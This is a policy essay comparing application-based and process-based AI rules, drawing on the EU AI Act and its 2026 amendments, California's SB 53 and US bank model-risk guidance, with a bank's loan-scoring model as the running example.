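# Process-based and application-based rules for governing AI systems

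## Two ways to write a rule for AI

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have mostly written two kinds of rule. An application-based rule applies to particular uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring or identifying faces in a crowd. A process-based rule requires an organisation to follow certain steps when it develops, checks and monitors AI, but leaves the design and results to the organisation. The best-known application-based law is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU published in 2024 and amended in 2026. American bank regulators have given process-based guidance on how banks should manage their mathematical models since 2011. In 2025 California passed a different kind of law, aimed at the few companies that build the most capable AI models.

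In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They complain that the press calls all of it "AI legislation", whether the subject is deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue AI systems. Asking whether a law targets applications or processes helps sort these laws, but the question conflates two choices that legislators make separately.

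### Trigger and duty

Every rule has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply to a system or firm. The trigger can be a use, a property of the model (such as the amount of computation used to train it), or a kind of firm. Every rule also imposes a duty, which can be a ban, a disclosure, a performance standard for the system, or a process the firm must follow. "Application-based" describes a rule's trigger and "process-based" describes its duty, so a single rule can be both.

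Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate what triggers a rule from what the rule requires. They describe a debate over whether to regulate "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, by model or by use, and then propose a third trigger, the company itself. A law might cover a developer once its yearly spending on AI research passes some amount. They deliberately leave open what the law should then require of the developer, since this trigger could work with either light or strict duties.

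Critics of AI laws often confuse problems with a law's trigger, which determines when it applies, with problems with the duties it imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based laws can burden the industry as much as rules on models do, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI. That objection applies at least as much to the duties as to the trigger, since a use-based law that required only one line of disclosure would discourage hardly any customers.

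Four regimes look like this once trigger and duty have a column each:

| Regime | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | A use, such as social scoring | A ban |
| EU AI Act, high-risk tier | A use, such as sorting job applications | Mostly processes, with some fixed standards |
| US guidance on banks' model risk | A kind of firm (a bank) that relies on quantitative models | Processes, which regulators recommend but do not enforce |
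| California's SB 53 | A kind of firm (a large developer of frontier models) | A process, plus disclosure |

Only the top row matches what most people picture as "application-based". The high-risk tier covers systems that may go on the market only if they meet a set list of requirements. A system's use determines whether the tier applies, but the duties are largely processes. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum describe the tier's core as a risk management system that the firm must keep running for as long as the product is in use. They class a requirement on the "statistical properties" of training data as a fixed limit, so the tier is a mixture. Colorado's legislature combined the same elements in a 2024 law on high-risk systems, which called for risk management programmes and impact assessments.

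The bank row fits the table least well because the guidance it describes is not binding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, covers nearly every kind of complex quantitative method, whatever a bank uses it for, though the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 study chapter from the body that advises the US government on science, defines a regulation as a binding command, so the bank guidance does not qualify. The table includes it because banks have worked with it and its predecessor for fifteen years.

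SB 53 requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill digest on CalMatters adds that a large developer must write, implement and publish its framework, so the duty covers both process and disclosure. A firm must both be large and develop frontier models to trigger the duty.

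None of the four rows has a trigger based purely on the model. The AI Act has one in its separate chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### A bank's loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to score people who apply for loans. The model takes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and estimates how likely that person is to default. The bank refuses the loan if that likelihood is above some cut-off.

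EU law distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If the bank buys its scoring model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that the Act applies mainly to providers, while deployers have lesser duties, such as watching for serious malfunctions and reporting them.

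The AI Act covers this model because of what it is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use, and the rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027. The classification does not depend on the bank's size.

The American guidance applies to the same model because it is a quantitative model inside a bank. It would also apply to a model that forecast withdrawals from savings accounts. The model's use matters at the next step, when the bank judges its materiality, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. The bank considers exposure (here, the size of the loan portfolio) and purpose, and it gives more material models a more rigorous validation, a critical check that the model is sound and performs as expected. American regulators once had separate guidance on examining credit scoring models, issued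 in 1997. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, withdrew it and the older general guidance when the new guidance came out.

If the loan model is an ordinary statistical one, SB 53 does not apply to it, because the bank is not a frontier developer.

If the bank replaces its scorer with a product built on a large language model, the applicants and loans stay the same, but who answers for the model, and to whom, changes a good deal. A large language model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many different tasks. The AI Act's definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, refers to models that can be "integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The EU's high-risk rules still apply, because the use has not changed. California's duties now fall on the company that trained the language model,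 if it is large enough, although that company has no part in deciding who gets a loan. The bank guidance formally no longer applies, because the agencies excluded generative AI and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks on its own, and told banks to work out suitable controls for such tools themselves.

### What a duty can demand

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based rules, which many people call prescriptive, apply when the firm acts and specify the equipment or method it must use. Performance-based rules apply to the output. They set a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. They require the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them, without specifying the technology or the result. Coglianese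 and Lazer note that other writers call this third type "process-based", and process-based AI rules belong to it.

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of production, identify where they could control each hazard, set and monitor a limit at each of those points, correct any breach and keep records. The plant chooses the limits, and nobody has to approve the plan in advance. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat can be in violation regardless of its plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required much less. Firms had to analyse their use of toxics and write a plan for reducing it, but did not have to carry out the plan. Both laws are management-based, so the label "process-based" is a poor guide to how demanding a rule is.

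Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance standards work well when the regulator can measure the harmful output cheaply. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, the regulator can dictate the method. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds, because firms know things about their own operations that would be expensive for the regulator to learn. They describe this benefit as potential because it depends on the regulator getting firms to take the public's goal seriously in their plans and then carry out those plans.

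The loan model does not fit neatly into this framework. Defaults are easy to count, but the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so wrongful refusals, which matter most to applicants, are hard to measure. A performance standard could cover defaults but would be hard to apply to wrongful refusals.

The National Academies' chapter refines the scheme with two distinctions. A rule can command means (do this) or ends (achieve or avoid that). It can also work at the micro level, on one particular cause of the problem, or at the macro level, on the problem as a whole. Invented commands for the loan model show the difference:

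| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Do not use the applicant's race as an input | Keep the error rate on a standard test below a set figure |
| **Macro** | Analyse how the model could harm applicants, and run a programme to prevent it | Do not discriminate unlawfully against applicants |

Management-based regulation belongs in the macro-means box. The macro-ends box holds general duties, with liability when the harm occurs. Coglianese and Crum use a command like the one in the micro-means box to show how a fixed rule can fail. A model trained without data on race can still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race.

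These terms are clumsy, but the everyday ones are less clear. Some professionals use "performance-based" for micro-ends rules and others use it for macro-means rules, though the two differ on both dimensions. "Prescriptive" usually refers to micro-means rules, yet an order to set up a management programme also prescribes something. The classification of a disclosure rule depends on its purpose. A duty to publish is micro-means if the aim is to inform the public, and macro-means if the aim is to make managers face the harm their firm does. SB 53's published frameworks could plausibly serve both purposes.

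Mixed regimes are also normal outside AI. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* found that safety regulators in the oil and gas industries of the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway used all four types together.

### Why "risk-based" settles nothing

EU and US officials both call their approach risk-based. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote to amend the law, presents the amendments as keeping the law's "risk-based approach". The Federal Reserve and the OCC also describe the bank guidance as risk-based.

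"Risk-based" means different things to different regulators. In the EU, the legislature sorts uses of AI in advance into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. Under the bank guidance, each bank sorts its own models, and regulators accept that two banks may rank similar models differently. Fry looked for an agreed definition of the term and found none. European meat inspection counts as risk-based because signs of danger in an animal or carcass lead to further examination. Australia's financial regulator also counts as risk-based, and its method relies on layers of managers, risk specialists and independent reviewers. In all these cases, somebody assesses risk and the assessment affects what happens next. A politician who promises risk-based AI law has therefore not yet chosen what would trigger the law or what duty it would impose.

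### Three positions and five questions

Advocates of rules on uses hold that harm depends on the setting. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much damage as a large general-purpose one, so the law should look at the proposed use and not at computing power. (The same essay suggests judging the risk of a use partly by the model's training data, which lets a fact about the model back in.)

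Advocates of process-based rules point to how varied AI is and how fast it changes. Coglianese and Crum think regulators cannot know enough to set limits in advance, and would require firms to keep their systems on a "leash" of constant human oversight. They would still allow some narrow fixed rules, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to a user who asks about self-harm.

The third camp wants to regulate the developers of general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the novel dangers of frontier AI come from a handful of companies, five to ten in the United States, and may arise during training, before a model has any use to regulate. They exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and would presumably exclude the ordinary loan scorer too.

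These positions compete less directly than their advocates suggest. The process camp is making a claim about duties, and the other two are making claims about triggers. When Coglianese and Crum come to the question of when to require a leash, they look at the tool and at the surroundings in which people use it, which is not far from a use trigger. A legislature can adopt all three positions at once, and the EU more or less has. The live disagreement is over which part of the law should carry the most weight, and it turns on five questions:

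1. Can anyone sort uses into tiers reliably? Rules on uses depend on it, since a misfiled system gets the wrong duties or none.
2. Do firms do what the rules require? The process camp has most at stake here, because the firm writes its own plan.
3. How do firms avoid or game the rules? Each design invites its own dodge, from redescribing a use, to keeping a model just under a compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a rule applies), to producing the paperwork without the work.
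4. Does harm fall, and at what cost? Full compliance with a useless rule protects nobody.
5. Do the rules fit general-purpose models, and agents built on them that carry out long tasks on their own? Such systems have no single use for a legislator to name, and their behaviour may be hard to validate in the way a bank validates a loan model.

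## The case for rules on uses, and how the EU AI Act applies them

Supporters of application-based rules argue that harm depends on the setting. The same face-matching software could let a phone check that the person holding it is the owner, or let police identify people in last week's footage of a demonstration or in a crowd on live camera. The law professors Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe how the Act treats such systems. Confirming that someone is who they claim to be carries no high-risk duties. Searching old footage falls in the high-risk tier, and the Act bans live identification by police in public places, with three exceptions.

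On this view the developer is also badly placed to prevent harm, because the harm depends on facts the developer never learns. The US Federal Trade Commission banned fake product reviews without restricting the makers of language models, a choice that *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* defends. A customer who wants help with an honest review and a spammer who wants a false one may type much the same request. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer can put into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. According to *How should AI be regulated?*, Ng would regulate those products rather than the motor, because holding motor makers liable for every product would limit what anyone could build with one. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), warns that only big businesses with large legal teams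 could afford to make general-purpose tools under such liability. Howard instead wants rules on applications in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

Regulating by use also allows stricter duties where an AI system could do more harm. A spam filter and a tool that advises judges on bail may rest on similar statistics, but duties strict enough for the bail tool would be excessive for the filter. The European Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so a law organised by use can leave most of the industry alone.

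The last argument is about who decides political questions, such as whether the police may scan a crowd. Kaminski and Selbst point out that public lawmakers answered this one themselves in the text of the Act, rather than leaving it to the private bodies that write technical standards. They are less impressed with the resulting list of bans, which includes one on predicting who will commit a crime and looks to them like a response to news stories about misused algorithms.

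### Punish misuse, or check the system first?

Americans who argue for regulating uses of AI usually want something quite different from what the EU has enacted. Perault (2025) states the American version plainly in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The essay appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm that backs technology startups and so has a stake in how AI is regulated.

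Perault argues that governments have long regulated the uses of technology rather than its development. American lawmakers placed no duties on the development of TCP/IP, the protocol that lets computers exchange data over the internet, but people who commit fraud online are still liable. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks a neighbour with a hammer but does not regulate how factories make hammers. For AI, Perault would enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices, with technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. He thinks new laws should address risks for which there is evidence, and their benefits should exceed their costs. He objects to rules on model development mainly because startups cannot afford the lawyers that large companies can, so the rules would protect incumbents. He adds that such rules do little for consumers,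 since fraudsters are liable regardless of what paperwork a model's developer has filed.

This leaves very little for an AI law to do. The trigger is harmful conduct, and the duty is a general one to obey the law.

The hammer is a selective example. Under European law, makers of lifts, toys and medical devices must show that their products meet safety requirements before selling them, and Kaminski and Selbst explain that the AI Act extends this product safety regime to AI. Governments have regulated some technologies by how they are used and others by how they are built, so a legislator cannot tell from history which approach to take to software that scores loan applicants.

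A person hit with a hammer knows what happened, but a person refused a loan may not know why. The European Commission justifies the Act partly on the ground that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been treated unfairly, and that existing law does not deal with this well enough. If the Commission is right, liability after the event will work much better for fraud than for biased loan scoring. Better-trained prosecutors would help, but someone would first have to suspect that the scoring was biased. Perault does not address harms that victims cannot see, and the choice between the two versions seems to depend mainly on how to handle them.

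The EU AI Act therefore still bases its rules on how a system is used, but adds duties before sale. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes an exemption for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But anyone who sells a system for a high-risk use needs suitable training data and records of how they built it, so a startup has to plan for those duties from the start. Perault's complaint about startups and lawyers applies to this law almost unchanged, even though the law regulates by use, as he recommends.

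Rules on uses suit some kinds of AI better than others. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates predictive models, which developers build for a specific task, from generative ones, which they build with no specific task in mind. The use of a loan-scoring model, for example, is known before anyone builds it. Kaminski and Selbst find the same assumption of a known use in the core of the Act, which is written for cases where one firm develops a system and another uses it for a particular purpose. That assumption no longer held when ChatGPT came out while the Act was still in draft, and lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models.

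### How the Act sorts a system

Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the first steps in classifying a product are to establish whether it is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The bank's loan scorer fits this definition if it learned from past loans how to weigh income against debts, but a fixed checklist that a credit officer typed into a spreadsheet probably does not.

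Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its sales material, promotional statements, manual and technical documentation. A brochure advertising the system to lenders is therefore evidence of its purpose, even if the manual is vague.

Next come the bans in Article 5. By the European Commission's count there are nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
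- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build face recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

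Several of the bans are narrower than their names suggest. The ban on reading emotions at work has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. With approval from a court or an independent authority, police may still use live identification to search for victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in certain serious crimes. Kaminski and Selbst warn of a cliff effect, in which a provider whose product is close to being banned has an incentive to redesign it just enough to be regulated instead.

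Of the Act's bans, the one on social scoring comes closest to covering the loan scorer. It applies to scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics when the scores lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Repayment history bears directly on a loan, so the ban does not cover the ordinary scorer. A bank that lowered applicants' scores because of who they associate with on social media would be much more likely to violate it.

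A system that is not banned can still be high-risk in either of two ways. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the rule as it stood before the 2026 amendment, which kept both. The first applies if the AI is a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. In either case, the law must also require an outside body to assess the product. AI in a surgical robot is a typical example. The second applies if the AI has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. The annex lists only particular uses within each field, so a timetable program is not high-risk just because a school uses it.

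The loan scorer falls under the Annex III entry for systems that judge the creditworthiness of individuals. The entry would not cover a model that scored only companies or one that looked for financial fraud. The European Commission explained how it interprets such limits in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

Lawmakers made Annex III easier to extend than the list of bans. The Commission can add a use without the full legislative process, but Kaminski and Selbst note two limits on this power. The new use must pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed, and it must belong to one of the eight existing fields, so covering a harm in any other field would require a new law.

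### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A use on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider has to satisfy one of four conditions, illustrated here with invented tools that a bank might use alongside its scorer:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as copying figures from scanned payslips into a form.
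- It improves the result of something a human has already done, such as the wording of a finished assessment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews the matter. An example is a tool that flags loan officers whose decisions have drifted from their usual practice.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

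The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so any system on the Annex III list that does this is always high-risk. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's economic situation or reliability. Scoring a loan applicant clearly fits this definition, so the bank's scorer remains high-risk even if a loan officer signs off on every decision.

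The provider decides whether a system that does not profile anyone counts as high-risk. It must write down its assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. Nobody checks the assessment beforehand. Kaminski and Selbst call this a significant potential loophole and expect it to encourage firms to add humans to their decision processes, whether or not those humans do any real work. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register but reduced the information providers must enter.

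### What the bank has to do

A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The table pairs each requirement with an invented example for a bank that built its own scorer.

| Article | Requirement | Loan scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find, evaluate and reduce risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, until the remainder is acceptable | Study what happens when busy staff treat the score as final |
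| 10 | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | Check that the past loans include enough self-employed people |
| 11 | Write documentation from which authorities can judge compliance | Record how the bank built and tested the scorer |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Keep a trace that lets the bank reconstruct a disputed score |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions on purpose, accuracy and limits | Warn that accuracy drops for people with short credit histories |
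| 14 | Design the system so that humans can oversee it | Let the loan officer see what drove a score and override it |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Choose an error rate and be ready to defend it |

Most of these are processes, but Kaminski and Selbst find substantive requirements in Articles 10 and 15, and in Article 9's requirement that the firm reduce the risk to an acceptable level. None of the articles contains a figure. A bank that wants to know how accurate its system must be will have to look to technical standards written by private European standards organisations. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a soft interior of standards.

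That weakens the democratic argument for rules on uses. Elected politicians decided that credit scoring is high-risk, but a technical committee will heavily influence what counts as a good enough credit scorer.

The data requirement also creates a practical problem. To test whether the scorer treats ethnic minorities unfairly, the bank may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally stops it from processing. The Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The provider must show that no other data would be adequate, keep the information secure, share it with nobody else and delete it once the bias is corrected. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended the exception to deployers, so a bank that bought its scorer can now run such a test too.

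A bank that buys its credit scorer must follow the provider's instructions. Because the system scores credit, the bank must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. The split between provider and deployer works awkwardly for human oversight. As Kaminski and Selbst read the Act, the provider decides how much oversight a system needs and tells the deployer, which has few direct duties under the law. A software company would tell a bank how closely its loan officers should watch the scores, although the bank knows those officers much better.

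Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. The comparison with lifts overstates how much outside checking this involves. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessment bodies. For everything else on that list, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and then attaches the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. National authorities can inspect the documents and the system afterwards. For banks, the financial supervisor generally does this.

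Companies that use a banned practice face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each case. The rejected applicant gets none of this money and, as Kaminski and Selbst observe, the Act gives individuals no right of redress. An applicant who wants compensation has to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, much as under Perault's version.

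### Why the high-risk duties are late

No provider has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements. They were due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in the amending regulation, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Accounts of the amendment give different dates because they refer to different steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and that text replaced amendments Parliament had passed in March. The Council agreed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

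The main reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. At the Commission's request, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing technical standards for the Act. A provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without one, each bank must decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and hope that its supervisor agrees. The European Union concluded that delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities would have made compliance too costly to justify keeping the August 2026 date. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on classification. The Act required it to publish them, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the guidelines on Annex III were still a draft in May.

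The first eight bans needed no technical standards, and they took effect in February 2025. Parliament and the Council could name the high-risk uses in 2024, but the duties attached to those uses depend on technical detail that nobody had written. A legislature that copied the EU's list without its standards would copy only the easier part of the rules. The new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are not ready, although the regulation requires the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time.

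Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only bought itself time. Raposo's complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and on that point the charge is mostly fair. A bank with a loan scorer faces nearly the same Articles 9 to 15 as before, sixteen months later. Some firms did get more than time:

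- The EU moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.
- A component that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.
- The Commission may switch off particular duties for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.
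- Small and medium-sized firms may use simpler technical documentation and a simpler quality management system.

Systems already in use may have much longer to comply. The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off depends on when the first unit was sold, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy by then can keep selling the same model under the old terms. A bank that starts using its credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep it for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Lenders refit such models as the economy changes, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether a refit counts as a significant design change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

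Other legislatures have had mixed experience with use tiers. Colorado's lawmakers passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024, then voted in August 2025 to postpone it before any of its duties had applied. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which places duties on "high-impact" AI in listed fields, took effect in January 2026.

### How the list of bans caught up with a new harm

The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these as one practice, but the amended Article 5 lists them as two separate points. The main targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone, usually a woman, into a fake nude.

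This is a fair test of how quickly lawmakers can update a list of uses to cover a harm its drafters left out. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the ban applied twenty-eight months later. The Commission could not use its power to extend Annex III, because that power covers only high-risk uses in the existing fields. A ban needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council, and this one might have taken longer if they had not already been amending the Act to move its deadlines. Victims had some protection in the meantime, because making or sharing such images can break criminal law. The ban fills a gap by covering the companies that supply the tools.

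An app that advertises fake nudes has an obvious intended purpose, but a general image generator can produce the same picture without being sold for that purpose. The European Union therefore wrote two tests for providers. A system falls under the ban if its intended purpose is to make such material. It also does if its design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. The word "reproducible" suggests that a single chance image would not be enough.

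For deployers, the ban stays a rule on use. They break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that designs posters using an image generator with poor safeguards does not break the ban, though the generator's provider may.

The second test for providers departs somewhat from a rule on uses, because it applies based on what a system can do and requires providers to maintain a set of precautions. The regulation's preamble suggests removing harmful material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse, all to be judged against the state of the art. Kaminski and Selbst, writing before the amendment, valued the Act's bans because they leave little room for interpretation. This ban leaves a lot of room, and regulators will have to judge image generators case by case.

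It also weakens, at least in part, the argument from fake reviews. A dishonest review looks like an honest one, so the company that runs the model can't see the harm. A realistic nude of an identifiable person is much easier for a filter to catch. The picture doesn't show whether the person consented, so under the preamble, providers of systems built for such images are expected to include a reliable way of collecting and proving consent. How much a developer can prevent seems to depend on the harm, and neither Ng's comparison to a motor nor Perault's to a hammer accounts for this.

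The ban applies only once a provider puts a system on the market or into service, so providers may still build models that can produce such images. In most cases, the Commission's AI Office handles enforcement when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the product built on it, or when the product is part of a very large online platform. The office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

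## The case for required processes, and how banks manage model risk

The EU's ban on nudification apps requires providers of image generators to keep reasonable safeguards but lets them choose which ones. Coglianese and Crum would write most AI law roughly this way.

They argue that a regulator who writes a fixed rule is generalising about similar products that cause known problems for fairly well-understood reasons. Car brakes fit that description, but AI doesn't. AI systems do jobs as varied as recommending films, steering cars and screening for tumours. Two systems with the same job can behave differently because their engineers chose different data, network designs or training objectives, and firms keep changing them after release. To set limits in advance, a regulator would have to know which designs and results were acceptable across all these systems, and firms know far more about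 this than the regulator does.

Coglianese and Crum also think fixed limits would deprive society of useful inventions that nobody has thought of yet. They worry about complacency too, because a road guardrail works with nobody watching it, while an AI system needs people who keep looking for new problems. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men because most of the past applicants it learned from were men. Coglianese and Crum want the law to make firms look for faults like that one.

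The argument is weaker for narrow tools, as they concede in a footnote. AI-assisted brakes can undergo the same test as any other brakes. A loan scorer is also narrow, so the variety of AI in general is a weak reason to avoid fixed limits on it. But a bank also uses models to value its investments, measure its risks and calculate how much capital it needs. A regulator setting fixed limits for all of a bank's models would face the same problem of variety on a smaller scale.

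### When the duty applies, what it contains and who checks

Coglianese and Crum would apply this duty only to some AI systems. They suggest asking whether a human who did the same job would face some kind of risk regulation. If so, the firm should normally have to manage the AI's risks as well. A loan scorer would qualify, for example, because a loan officer works under lending law.

If the human would not face regulation, the legislator should ask what new risk the AI brings and how bad the worst outcome could be. With a film recommender, the worst outcome might be that customers cancel their subscriptions. A robot car delivering pizza might crash near a college campus. Coglianese and Crum would then do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, using the mistakes humans already make as the baseline. They would count harms from building a system, such as collecting sensitive data from the web, as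 well as harms from using it.

A firm under the duty would write down what its system is for, how people use it and how it might fail or hurt someone. It would then test the system, fix what it found, check that the fixes worked and repeat the process. The regulator might also require particular practices, such as red-teaming (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses) or a channel for users to report harm. Requirements would be stricter for systems with a bad record and for general-purpose systems, which can do more kinds of damage. Under the strictest requirements, the firm might need the regulator to approve its plan.

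Coglianese and Crum would also have the regulator look at what the firm trained its system to do. For example, a social media company might train its algorithm only to maximise the time people spend watching. A lender could train a credit-scoring model to predict who will repay or who will bring in the most profit, and a model trained on profit might favour people who run up late fees.

They are least specific about who checks the firm. They expect some firms to "go through the motions" and write plans for show without continuing oversight, so they say there must be "auditing of some sort". They leave open whether the auditor should be a regulator or a private company, which records the auditor should see, and whether the public should see those records. They cite lower pollution and less food poisoning under similar laws as grounds for optimism, but those laws came with inspectors and reporting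 rules.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. But the car also had a human at the wheel whose job was to monitor the system, and she was allegedly watching television on her phone. The company could have met a rule that merely required human oversight, so somebody also has to check whether the oversight works. American bank regulators have been writing guidance on that problem since at least 2000.

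### What regulators asked of banks in 2011

US bank regulators' fullest answer to model risk was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after the letter it was issued in. By then banks were using models for more and more decisions, partly because regulators had changed the rules on how much capital banks must hold, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

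The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. A method based entirely on expert judgement also counted if it produced a number. They traced model risk mainly to errors in models and to the use of sound models for purposes they don't suit. A bank that built its loan scorer on data from salaried borrowers and then used it for market traders would face model risk even if every calculation were correct.

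Development was supposed to begin with a clear statement of purpose. Developers had to show that their data suited that purpose and document the model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it was weak. They also had to test it with extreme inputs and under unusual market conditions. For the loan scorer, that might mean scoring an applicant with no income or simulating a year in which unemployment doubles.

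The agencies did not trust a model's users to find its faults. Users tend to report errors only when the errors hurt their own results. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume will soon report a scoring model that rejects too many applicants, but may never mention one that approves too many.

The guidance relied heavily on independent validation. It generally expected validators to be people who had not built the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. If validators found significant problems, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under tight limits, until the problems were fixed.

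The agencies called the principle behind this "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can get a model changed. It depended on three things:

- **Incentives.** Validators should be separate from developers, and their pay should reflect the quality of their reviews.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to argue with the developers, and they need to know the business.
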